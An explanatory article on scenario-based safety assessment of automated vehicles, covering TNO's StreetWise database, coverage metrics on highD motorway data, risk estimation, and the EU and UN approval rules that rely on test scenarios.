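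In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) write that a useful measure of coverage should be a percentage, and that 100% should be attainable in practice. They take both requirements from earlier work on testing robots. Kilometres driven and simulations run have no upper limit, so neither gives a percentage. A list of categories is finite, so an engineer can tick off every entry. The three TNO researchers tested four such measures on recordings of German motorway traffic.

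### How StreetWise finds a cut-in

They extracted the scenarios with a method from StreetWise, TNO's scenario database. According to *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024), StreetWise starts from lists of detected road users, with the type, position, speed and heading of each over time. These lists take up about a hundredth of the space of raw sensor data and do not depend on the make of the sensor. Software looks for activities such as braking or changing lane, combines them into scenarios, and fits curves to reduce each scenario to a few parameters. The database stores these parameters without the raw data.

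StreetWise can recognise dozens of categories automatically. Many others exist only as written descriptions, and TNO grades each category from 1 (somebody has thought of it) to 5 (the definition has long been stable and the statistics are accurate). Automotive World carried an announcement that Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, was adding the StreetWise database to its validation process for self-driving lorries.

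The extraction method comes from *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020). A vehicle counts as accelerating if its speed has risen by at least 0.1 metres per second over the past second and goes on to rise by more than 1 metre per second in total. The software detects the ego vehicle's lane changes by tracking the distances to the lane markings. When the vehicle crosses the left-hand marking, that marking becomes the right-hand one, so the measured distances jump. After tagging these activities, the software searches for the two-step sequence of tags that defines a cut-in.

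Four hours of driving, mostly on motorways, included 36 cut-ins. The software found 33 of them and reported three that had not happened. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 98%. The software's total of 36 is correct only because the three missed cut-ins and the three false ones cancel out, and the gaps and speeds of the false ones are still included in the statistics.

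The misses are also unlikely to be random. The software missed four scenarios, one of them from a second category. In three of the four, the other vehicle emerged from the sensors' blind spot beside the ego vehicle, a blind spot that a drone does not have. A car that cuts in from there is probably close, so the database may be missing some of the cases that testers need most.

*Following* and *changing lane* are enough for a motorway, but city traffic needs more activities. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023) adds turning, reversing and standing still, as well as tags for how road users interact with their surroundings and with each other. A simple threshold for how fast the vehicle rotates would miss both quick and slow turns, so turning needs a more careful definition.

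### Ten seconds with each of 109,986 vehicles

The highD data set covers more than 40,000 kilometres of driving by cars and lorries, filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. In the coverage experiment, de Gelder and colleagues treated each vehicle as the ego vehicle and assumed it could detect other vehicles up to 100 metres away. They ended each recording 100 metres before the vehicle's last position, so that traffic ahead would not suddenly vanish from the drone's view. This produced 109,986 small data sets. The distance averages about 360 metres per vehicle, or about 260 without the last 100 metres, which takes roughly ten seconds at motorway speed.

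The software searched these data sets for ten categories.

| Category | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Leading vehicle cruising | 102,308 |
| Leading vehicle accelerating | 22,296 |
| Leading vehicle decelerating | 20,351 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 5,052 |
| Cut-in in front of the ego vehicle | 2,992 |
| Cut-out in front of the ego vehicle | 3,069 |
| Ego vehicle changes lane with a vehicle behind | 2,156 |
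| Ego vehicle merges into an occupied lane | 819 |
| Ego vehicle overtakes | 38,147 |
| Another vehicle overtakes the ego vehicle | 40,307 |

The total is 237,497, but many of these scenarios are the same event seen from different vehicles' points of view. When a car moves into a gap between two vehicles in the next lane, the vehicle behind the gap experiences a cut-in, the vehicle that had been following the car experiences a cut-out, and the car itself merges into an occupied lane. This one lane change counts as three scenarios, so the number of independent observations is well below 237,497.

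### Four measures

*Tag-based coverage* compares the scenarios with the ODD. It measures whether every tag occurs often enough in every category:

coverage<sub>tag</sub>(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories).

*N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and *n* is the number required. The sum runs over every pair of tag and category. For a small invented example, take two categories and two tags:

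| | Cut-in | Leading vehicle decelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 10 | 25 |
| Darkness | 4 | 0 |

With *n* = 10, the 25 counts only as 10, so the score is

(10 + 4 + 10 + 0) / (10 × 2 × 2) = 24/40 = 0.6.

The fifteen surplus cases of braking in rain cannot make up for the missing cases in darkness. The choice of *n* matters, since the same four counts give 0.75 for *n* = 1 and 0.39 for *n* = 25.

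The other three measures compare the scenarios with the recordings they came from, to see how much of the traffic the categories have left out. *Time-based coverage* is the share of time instants that fall within at least one scenario. More generally, if *M*(*t*) is the number of scenarios under way at time *t*,

coverage<sub>time</sub>(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *M*(*t*)) / (*n* × number of time instants).

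*Actor-based coverage* is the share of relevant road users that appear in at least one scenario. If *A* is the set of relevant actors and *B* the set of actors in scenarios, it is

coverage<sub>actor</sub> = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|.

"Relevant" can mean, for instance, that the actor comes within 50 metres of the ego vehicle. An actor might be close for ten seconds and take part in a scenario for only four of those seconds, yet still count in full. *Actor-over-time-based coverage* corrects for this by giving that actor a score of 0.4 and averaging the scores of all relevant actors.

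### What the ten categories covered

De Gelder and colleagues used 18 tags: two for the type of vehicle, eight for its initial position relative to the ego vehicle, two for whether it was much slower or faster, and six for its activities. With *n* = 10, tag-based coverage was 100%. The rarest combination, in which the ego vehicle changes lane ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right, occurred 12 times. With *n* = 100, nine of the 180 combinations occur fewer than 100 times, and coverage calculated from the published counts is 96.6%.

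These tags are less specific than the grouped tags that define a category, because each can refer to any vehicle near the ego vehicle. All 2,992 cut-ins have the tag "car", and 2,273 also have the tag "truck", but the lorry may have been driving in another lane rather than cutting in. A tester who wants to know how many lorries cut in needs a separate count.

The 18 tags in the experiment describe only the vehicles and their movements, not the weather, light or shape of the road. A full score therefore shows that the data contain varied traffic, but not whether any of it was recorded in the rain. De Gelder and colleagues recommend taking the tags from the ODD, for instance by choosing those in ISO 34504 that match an ODD written according to ISO 34503.

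Time-based coverage was about 75%. During the remaining time, either no other vehicle was doing anything on the list or there was no other vehicle.

For the actor-based measure, de Gelder and colleagues drew an imaginary box around the ego vehicle and varied its size. They counted only *main actors*, the vehicles without which the scenario would not exist. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, coverage was 100% up to 10 metres. It was incomplete at 15 metres because in a traffic jam the box also contains a second vehicle ahead, which has no role in any of the ten categories.

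Coverage fell substantially when the box became wide enough to include the neighbouring lanes. A vehicle in a neighbouring lane is a main actor only in certain situations, such as overtaking, and a vehicle two lanes away never is. Extending the box backwards also lowered coverage. The actor-over-time measure gave almost the same result for vehicles ahead in the same lane and slightly lower results elsewhere.

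These gaps are more informative than the percentages. For example, the ego vehicle and a vehicle two lanes away can move into the same space in the lane between them at the same time, and none of the ten categories describes that conflict.

### A score that depends on the list

De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise time-based coverage from 75% to 100% without any more driving. The addition is reasonable, since an automated vehicle also has to drive properly on an empty road, but it mostly labels the time the other categories left uncovered. In their more extreme example, two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would cover every instant of any recording but provide almost no information about the traffic.

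A more complete list of categories can also lower the score. Suppose the researchers added an eleventh category for vehicles that stop on the motorway and found two instances. With *n* = 10, tag-based coverage would fall from 100% to at most 92.7%, although the database would be more useful. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to score highly on both kinds of measure, because covering all the traffic requires rare categories, which have few tagged examples. Some combinations, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, hardly ever occur, so 100% may not be a sensible aim. The researchers leave the choice of suitable thresholds to future work.

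Detection errors also affect the scores. False detections of cut-ins increase the number of instants covered, while missed cut-ins can give even a good list of categories a low score. A coverage figure should therefore be reported with the list, the value of *n* and the detector's error rates.

Even then, the comparison is with the conditions the vehicle was designed for, which may differ from those it will meet. The StreetWise report calls the conditions it will meet the *target operational domain*. If a motorway system's ODD excludes roadworks but its customers drive through them anyway, tests can cover the entire ODD and still miss this danger. Neurohr and colleagues ask for evidence that the set of scenario classes is complete, or a reason for each omission. They also want manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release and keep the set up to date.

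### Missing details and missing variety

If a recording leaves out a motorcyclist riding beside the ego vehicle during a cut-in, the cut-in still counts towards coverage, but its description lacks an important detail. In the highD paper, this is a failure of *completeness*, the extent to which the data are free from missing values. Details may be missing from the recording itself, or they may be recorded but left out of the scenario. De Gelder and colleagues do not yet have a measure for either problem.

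A category can also have many complete scenarios that are too similar. The count of 2,992 cut-ins would be the same if every one had a gap of 60 metres. To measure the spread of values, an engineer has to choose parameters and compare their distributions. In the thesis, de Gelder proposes a representativeness metric for generated test scenarios. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of values would have to shift to match another. A good score means that the generated scenarios resemble real ones and vary as much.

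However, if testers can do only a limited number of runs and choose parameter values by how often each occurs in real traffic, they assume that frequent cases are the ones that matter for safety. Neurohr and colleagues warn that this can exclude rare and dangerous combinations from testing.

### How much data is enough?

Measuring coverage against a fixed list of ten categories can't reveal categories missing from the list, however much data is collected. The highD paper describes a method by Hauer and colleagues (2019) for estimating how many scenario types testers have not yet addressed. Hartjen and colleagues (2020) count the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in recordings. When further driving adds few new sequences, the collection is approaching saturation, but the count can't be converted to a percentage of coverage because nobody knows the total number of sequences.

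Saturation is slow because some types of scenario are rare. If a type occurs at random once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance of missing it in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−*T*/1000</sup>, so a recording team needs about 3,000 hours for a 95% chance of seeing it once. There may be a great many such types. The StreetWise report describes the distribution as heavy-tailed and notes that drivers can meet a scenario for the first time after millions of kilometres. It concludes that no single organisation can collect enough scenarios for a large ODD, such as one that spans several EU countries, and suggests that companies share them. Fixed cameras can also help, as TNO describes them as 100 times faster than measurement vehicles for collecting particular scenarios.

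Within a known category, the question is whether there are enough examples to estimate how the parameters are distributed. De Gelder's thesis uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump at each recorded value and adds the bumps together. The expected error of the resulting curve is

E ∫ (*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² d*x*,

where *f* is the true distribution and *f̂* the estimate. The true distribution is unknown, so the error itself has to be estimated from the data. A lower error means that the data are more complete, which is a different use of "complete" from the one in the highD paper. The error never reaches zero, so this measure cannot reach 100% either.

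The error also becomes much harder to reduce as the number of parameters grows. By a standard result for this kind of estimate, halving it takes about 2.4 times as much data for one parameter and 4.8 times as much for five. Because the errors are squared, the common values dominate. An estimate can be excellent for gaps of 40 to 80 metres and poor for gaps below 10 metres, where most of the danger is. For such extremes, the StreetWise report offers a separate method that fits a distribution only to the values beyond a chosen threshold.

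### From counts to risk

Categories are also the units in which StreetWise adds up risk. For each category *C*, de Gelder and colleagues multiply how often it occurs by how likely it is to end in harm:

Risk(*C*) = E[*n*<sub>*C*</sub>] · ∫ *p*(*I*(*S*)) · *R*(*S*) · *p*(*S* | *C*) d*S*.

The first factor is the *exposure*, the expected number of occurrences per hour of driving. In the integral, *p*(*S* | *C*) is the probability density of scenario instance *S* within the category, *R*(*S*) is 1 if the simulated vehicle collides and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*I*(*S*)) is the probability of a specified injury.

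If the average speed in the highD data was 100 km/h, the 2,992 cut-ins amount to about ten per hour, close to the nine per hour in the four-hour drive. If a tester draws 3,000 cut-ins at random from the distribution and the vehicle avoids a collision in all of them, the probability of a collision in any one cut-in is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At ten cut-ins an hour, that could still mean a collision every 100 hours, which is far too often. Testers therefore use *importance sampling*, in which they simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic and give each a lower weight in the result.

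The StreetWise report uses an adaptive cruise control in three categories to illustrate how the amount of recorded data affects the estimate. The uncertainty shrinks as the data increase from 20 to 60 hours, but the bands shown represent only the uncertainty due to limited data. The report also lists inaccurate measurements, imperfect simulation and oversimplified scenarios as sources of uncertainty, and adding more hours of the same recordings does not reduce these.

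To obtain the vehicle's total risk, an engineer has to combine the categories, and StreetWise categories can overlap. Suppose cut-ins cause 2 collisions per million hours and driving in rain causes 3, with 1 of these being a cut-in in the rain. Simple addition gives 5, but that collision appears in both figures, and the correct total is 4. In general,

Risk(*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂) = Risk(*C*₁) + Risk(*C*₂) − Risk(*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂).

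If the overlap is hard to calculate, de Gelder and colleagues accept the simple sum as an upper bound. This is a cautious way to check whether the risk stays below a limit, but it can mislead someone comparing two software releases, because an improvement in handling cut-ins in the rain would count twice. The bound also holds only for the listed categories. A missing category makes the total too low, and double counting won't necessarily offset this.

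### Vehicles that fail the easier test

All of this assumes that test results generalise to untested cases. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that they often do not. Most test methods rely on the autopilot having two properties, which the researchers call rationality and determinacy. A *rational* autopilot that copes with a difficult test also copes with easier ones, so if it handles a cut-in at 20 metres, it handles the same cut-in at 60. A *determinate* autopilot that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it from any point along the way. If it handles a cut-in that begins at 60 metres and the gap shrinks to 40 during the manoeuvre, it should also pass a test that begins at that moment.

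Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots, and most lacked these properties. They conclude that strong guarantees are impossible for now and recommend designing autopilots to have both properties. They also criticise some tests for failing autopilots in situations that no vehicle could handle, and others for being too lenient. For example, when a vehicle can pass a green light at its current speed, a careful autopilot and a reckless one get the same result.

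The objection applies when a tester concludes from a few runs per category that the category is safe. It does not apply directly to the highD measures, which describe recorded traffic before anyone has tested a vehicle. The StreetWise calculation partly answers the objection because it allows *R*(*S*) to be random. An average over randomly drawn scenarios estimates the failure rate even if the failures follow no pattern, but it requires many more runs and gives a rate for the whole category, with no assurance about any particular cut-in.

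*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* attributes the difficulty to the ambiguity of "coverage", which can mean the share of possible scenarios that testers have explored, the share of dangerous scenarios they have found, or the share of the system's weaknesses they have uncovered. The last is the most important for safety and the hardest to measure. Hardly any of the 86 papers it reviews discuss how the three are related. For example, a search that rates danger only by the time until the ego vehicle hits the car in front can explore a category thoroughly and still miss every sideways collision.

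### Putting probabilities on operating conditions

Tag-based coverage gives every combination equal weight, however rare it is on the road. In September 2026, Wiesbrock argued in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that this is not enough for systems built with machine learning. Such a system will always make some mistakes, and developers can't repair them one by one, so the meaningful result is a failure rate, which depends on the mixture of test cases.

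Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Both testers had many examples of each animal, but they got the wrong figure because their proportions of cats and dogs didn't match Germany's.

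The proposed remedy is a *probabilistically extended ontology*, which divides the operating conditions into classes and assigns each class a probability. Listing these probabilities directly would be infeasible for a realistic ODD, so the modeller specifies how common each condition is overall and uses functions to describe how the conditions influence each other. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The functions are needed because overall frequencies alone don't determine how often conditions occur together. If it rains 10% of the time and is dark 40% of the time, rain in darkness could occur anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time, and the figure is 4% only if rain and darkness are independent.

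With such a model, testers can draw representative cases and calculate when to stop. To estimate a failure rate *p* to within ±*d*, they need about

*n* = (*z* / *d*)² · *p*

cases, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a margin of half that, this is about 15,400 cases. For 1 in a million, with the margin again at half, it is 15.4 million. Wiesbrock expects testers to need simulation to reach such numbers.

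Testers can also re-weight existing results, as the two testers could have done with the true ratio of cats to dogs. This works only if the test cases cover every class that matters, because no weight can correct for an empty class. Since the classes do not overlap, testers can add their risks without double counting.

An average over representative cases can still hide a serious weakness. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system may overlook a person on the railway track in at most 1 case in 100 million. The system misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows, but it meets the limit on average because it does far better with people with light skin. Wiesbrock proposes testing each group against the limit separately, which again requires enough cases in every category.

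The worked model is for trains, which have simpler surroundings than cars because the track fixes where they can go. A model of road traffic would need far more probabilities, and databases such as StreetWise are an obvious source. But the highD recordings come from six places, and in a model built on them, about one scenario in 290 would be a merge into an occupied lane. That figure could be badly wrong for a busy junction where two motorways join.

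## Scenarios in vehicle approval rules

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs *type approval* before it can sell a new model. An approval authority checks the model against the regulations, usually with help from a testing organisation called a *technical service*. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The first international rules for automated driving included tests with numerical pass marks, but newer ones rely more on an argument that the manufacturer must write.

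### A cut-in with a pass mark

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads, originally at up to 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

In its original version, the regulation requires the system to avoid hitting a car that cuts in, provided three conditions hold. The other car must keep a constant speed, lower than the ego vehicle's. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed difference *v*, must also be greater than

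*v* / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The formula describes a vehicle that takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs a gap of 0.35*v* + *v*²/12 metres, and dividing that gap by *v* gives the time.

The regulation also specifies that the gap is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, a moment that the word "cut-in" alone does not define.

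| Speed difference | Required time to collision | Corresponding gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |

If a car travelling at 30 km/h cuts in 10 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, the second vehicle must avoid a collision. If the gap is 8 metres, a collision would not break this particular requirement, though the system must still try to reduce the danger.

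The technical service chooses the values for each test and must record them so that others can repeat it. The service must vary the gap, the speed difference and the sideways speed, and include some cut-ins that no vehicle could avoid. The requirement sets the pass criterion, so the criterion applies to any combination of values that meets the conditions. The regulation therefore defines a category with formal limits, much like an abstract scenario, and the technical service chooses the instances.

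The formula assumes that the other car's speed is constant, but the technical service must also test cut-ins in which that car accelerates or brakes. For those runs, the assessor has to rely on the general duty to minimise risk, which has no numerical threshold.

The open-source collection *OSC-ALKS-scenarios* translates the regulation's tests into OpenSCENARIO XML and gives parameter ranges for varying them. It has separate scenarios for avoidable and unavoidable cut-ins. The files are not part of the regulation, so a technical service can use other values.

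Separate ranges for gap and speed difference cannot distinguish the two kinds of cut-in, because the limit depends on both values together. If a tester draws speed differences of 20 to 40 km/h and gaps of 5 to 20 metres independently and uniformly, about 26% of the draws fall below the formula's limit. A tester who counted every collision as a failure would blame the vehicle for some collisions below that limit.

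### What the EU asks of scenarios

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles used for transport within a predefined area, transport between fixed points, or automated valet parking. It defines a scenario as "a sequence or combination of situations" used to assess safety requirements, a definition that covers both qualitative categories and quantitative instances.

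The 2022 text distinguishes three kinds of scenario. *Nominal* scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other traffic. *Critical* scenarios involve either edge cases, such as unexpected conditions that are exceptionally unlikely, or insufficiencies of the system itself. *Failure* scenarios involve a fault in the driving system or another part of the vehicle.

A single category can contain nominal, critical and failure scenarios. A cut-in at 60 metres is nominal, one at a few metres may be critical, and either becomes a failure scenario if the radar stops working. A manufacturer that lists "cut-in" as covered has therefore not shown which of the three types it tested. Some instances are also hard to classify. A close cut-in on a busy motorway is dangerous but not exceptionally rare, so it fits neither the definition of a nominal scenario nor the example of a critical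 one.

For crossing paths, the regulation calculates time to collision by dividing the vehicle's distance from the other road user's line of movement by the vehicle's speed. The zebra-crossing test described earlier uses the same calculation as its trigger, so the pedestrian sets off at a "time to collision" of 2.5 seconds even though the car would pass without touching anyone. The general definition refers to a collision that would actually happen, but the formula does not include the pedestrian's arrival time.

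Approval uses two sets of scenarios. According to DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a methodological document from the French transport ministry, the regulation contains a minimum set of about ten scenarios, mostly with parameters. The manufacturer must add others, using a method that covers reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including failures. Sources for these added scenarios include accident data, driving experience and expert analysis.

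The manufacturer has to document its acceptance criteria, how it selected the nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and how it demonstrated compliance. The overall standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. The European Commission defined unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A single test run cannot show that a vehicle meets this standard, because the vehicle could avoid one difficult cut-in and still crash more often than human drivers do.

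The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 24 March, added specific provisions for valet parking and removed the limit on how many such vehicles a manufacturer can have approved. The draft recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, say that valet parking needs validation through selected scenarios because it takes place in parking areas at very low speed. They also call for bringing several definitions closer to the UN's, so the consolidated text is a safer source of definitions for a new application than the 2022 original.

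### A French list that proves nothing by itself

The French ministry's document includes lists of functional scenarios that seminar participants drew up in September 2024. The lists have no regulatory value. DGITM does not want manufacturers to treat passing every scenario on an official list as proof of safety, because the regulator would then be responsible for choosing the right scenarios, a responsibility that EU law places on the manufacturer.

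The proposal is to use the list more narrowly, to check for scenarios the manufacturer has not considered. If such a scenario falls within the system's ODD, the authority has grounds to suspect that the manufacturer overlooked other foreseeable situations too. This check cannot show that the vehicle responds safely.

The regulator lists families of scenarios that represent common situations in common ODDs. The manufacturer explains which families lie outside its ODD and identifies the most severe cases in the rest. Testers choose parameter values and pass criteria only after these steps, and DGITM mentions drawing the values at random.

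This explains why the lists stay at the level of categories. A list of instances would encourage manufacturers to prepare for those instances, and it would soon be too long to use. DGITM also wants the lists to cover more than two-vehicle collisions. Its suggested starting points include driving test manoeuvres, accident statistics, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, second collisions caused by avoiding a first, and what it calls "respectful anticipation", such as slowing down to let somebody merge.

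It leaves out rules with a yes-or-no answer, such as stopping at a stop sign. Vague rules in the highway code, such as the duty not to surprise other road users, cover many situations but are difficult to turn into a pass criterion.

The weak point is the *severity envelope*, the set of worst cases in each family. DGITM assumes that a vehicle that responds safely to these cases will also respond safely to all milder ones. Li and colleagues called this property rationality, and autopilots often lack it. A manufacturer who relies on the envelope should therefore also test milder cases, and the random draws would help with that.

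### Two UN instruments, neither yet binding everywhere

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two instruments on automated driving systems. They share most of their technical provisions but belong to different treaties.

| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States | 1958 Agreement, under which countries recognise each other's approvals |
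| How it takes effect | Each party decides how to bring it into national rules | Adopted automatically unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months |
| When | Depends on the country | About 30 January 2027 |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month. For Regulation No. 185, the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) is the better guide. The six months run from the notice's date, 30 July 2026.

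According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each party is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation and must give notice if it finds that it cannot. NHTSA has since begun updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. China has gone further, with a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A Chinese representative had earlier described the country's national rules as based on the draft UN text, with more detailed provisions added.

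Both UN instruments require an audited safety management system, credible test environments, a safety case, and monitoring after release. UN News reports that the automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

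Scenarios have their own annex, numbered 5 in the Global Technical Regulation and 7 in Regulation No. 185. According to the drafting papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, it covers scenario generation and *behavioural competencies*, the things a vehicle must be able to do in its ODD, such as giving way to a pedestrian. A January 2026 paper calls the approach "ODD-based". Like tag-based coverage, the approach therefore starts with the operating conditions and then identifies what the vehicle may meet in them.

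The annex's first table also covers other road users, and lists the behaviours of animals as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some entries have figures, and a May 2026 amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared for cases in which the vehicle falls back to a safer state. These figures do not provide a formula for determining whether a given cut-in was avoidable.

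Authorities can also run *confirmatory tests* to check the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposed explanation of how to choose scenarios for these tests. The choice depends on the driving function, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the manufacturer's safety claims. This directs testing to the claims that matter most. But an assessor who looks only at the manufacturer's scenarios will not notice a missing category, so an outside list like the French one is a useful second source.

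### Where categories and instances fit in a safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a *safety case* as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), which covers low-speed automated vehicles, a manufacturer's safety case report should define the vehicle and how it will operate, then present the safety analysis, test results and management systems. For this to be a safety case, the manufacturer must also explain why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the conclusion.

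For the cut-in, part of the argument might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Form of scenario |
|---|---|---|
| We considered the traffic in the ODD | A list of situations, including cut-ins, with reasons for omissions | Categories |
| We tested a suitable range of cut-ins | Limits and distributions for gap and speed, with their sources | A category with parameter ranges |
| The vehicle handled them | Results of each run, with the software version and pass criteria | Instances |
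| It still handles them on the road | Incident reports and monitoring data | New instances, and sometimes a new category |

Categories and instances support different claims, so having many of one does not make up for having too few of the other. Passing ten thousand cut-in tests is no evidence that a car can handle a vehicle reversing on the motorway. A complete list of categories shows that someone considered reversing vehicles, but not that the car can avoid one.

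The second claim is the easiest to neglect because it falls between the two levels of the TNO–Delft framework. Somebody has to justify why the smallest gap tested was 8 metres and not 4. In UN Regulation No. 157, the formula justifies that choice for constant-speed cut-ins. Under the newer rules, the manufacturer has to justify such choices for every category, and the authority has to judge whether the justification is good enough.

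This is a reasonable trade-off, because a regulator could not write a formula for every situation in a city, and fixed tests tempt manufacturers to tune a system to them. The drawback is that two authorities may disagree about the same argument, whereas two laboratories can both check a time to collision. In an early sign of trouble, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa, according to a British paper from September 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs. A guidance document from November 2026 and a series of workshops are meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

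After approval, the argument is most likely to change as a result of monitoring. If a vehicle nearly hits a car that is being towed backwards, engineers can store the encounter as an instance, then decide whether it belongs to an existing category. If it does, they may need to widen the parameter ranges. If it doesn't, the list of categories behind the first claim was incomplete, and the management system should specify who extends it and which tests to repeat.

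UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation call for requirements, documents and scenarios, but not a formal ontology, and the published summaries of the two new UN instruments do not mention one either. A manufacturer could keep its categories in a spreadsheet. MISRA's white paper *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) provides an ontology of terms and a structure of claims for a safety argument, but it is non-binding guidance. The practical reason to use an ontology is that a long argument is easier to check if terms such as "cut-in" mean the same thing throughout.

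### Sharing scenarios between databases

A shared meaning matters more when the scenarios come from several organisations, as in the SUNRISE framework for querying separate databases. This *federated* approach lets companies keep control of recordings that were expensive to collect, and nobody has to maintain one enormous database.

GlobalAutoRegs lists two papers that France and the United Kingdom brought to the UN in January 2024, a French one on coordinating scenario libraries and a British one on a UN scenario catalogue. Workshops followed, including one in Paris in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information Sharing for Scenario-based Assessments*, the workshops were meant to discuss the growing use of scenarios in assessment and to develop recommendations, if any, for the regulations.

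In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a Task Force on Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information. Its first meeting is due to be held online on 17 December 2026. The agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs covers the group's terms of reference, its timeline and deliverables for 2027, and presentations by countries and other organisations on their scenario work. "Scenario-relevant information" could include less than complete scenarios. For example, an authority might learn a good deal from a list of scenario categories and their frequencies without seeing any recordings.

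### What a common vocabulary would have to settle

ISO 34504 provides shared tags but leaves many thresholds open. For two databases to exchange cut-ins and count them together, their owners would need to agree on at least the following:

| Question | Why it matters for the cut-in |
|---|---|
| When does it begin? | Measuring at the lane marking or 0.3 m beyond it gives different gaps |
| Which points on the vehicles count? | A gap between bumpers is several metres shorter than one between centres |
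| Who must change lane? | Otherwise the ego vehicle could move in behind the other car |
| How far ahead is still a cut-in? | A more distant limit raises the count and lowers the average danger |
| Is it a category, a range or an instance? | "Scenario" can refer to any of them |
| What makes it critical? | The answer may depend on the gap, on rarity or on the system under test |
| Which version of the definition applies? | A later change can alter old counts |

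They do not have to choose the same values for everything, because a database that kept the original measurements could convert its results. The starting moment and reference points are the most urgent, because without them a recorded gap of 10 metres has no clear meaning.

A single word can matter a great deal in the UN texts. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would replace "parameters" in the safety case provisions with "attributes and their respective values". In May 2026, experts considered whether to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, but under the new definition a duty towards all road users would apply to every animal, and some experts asked whether a vehicle should have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to explore the proposal further at their July meeting.
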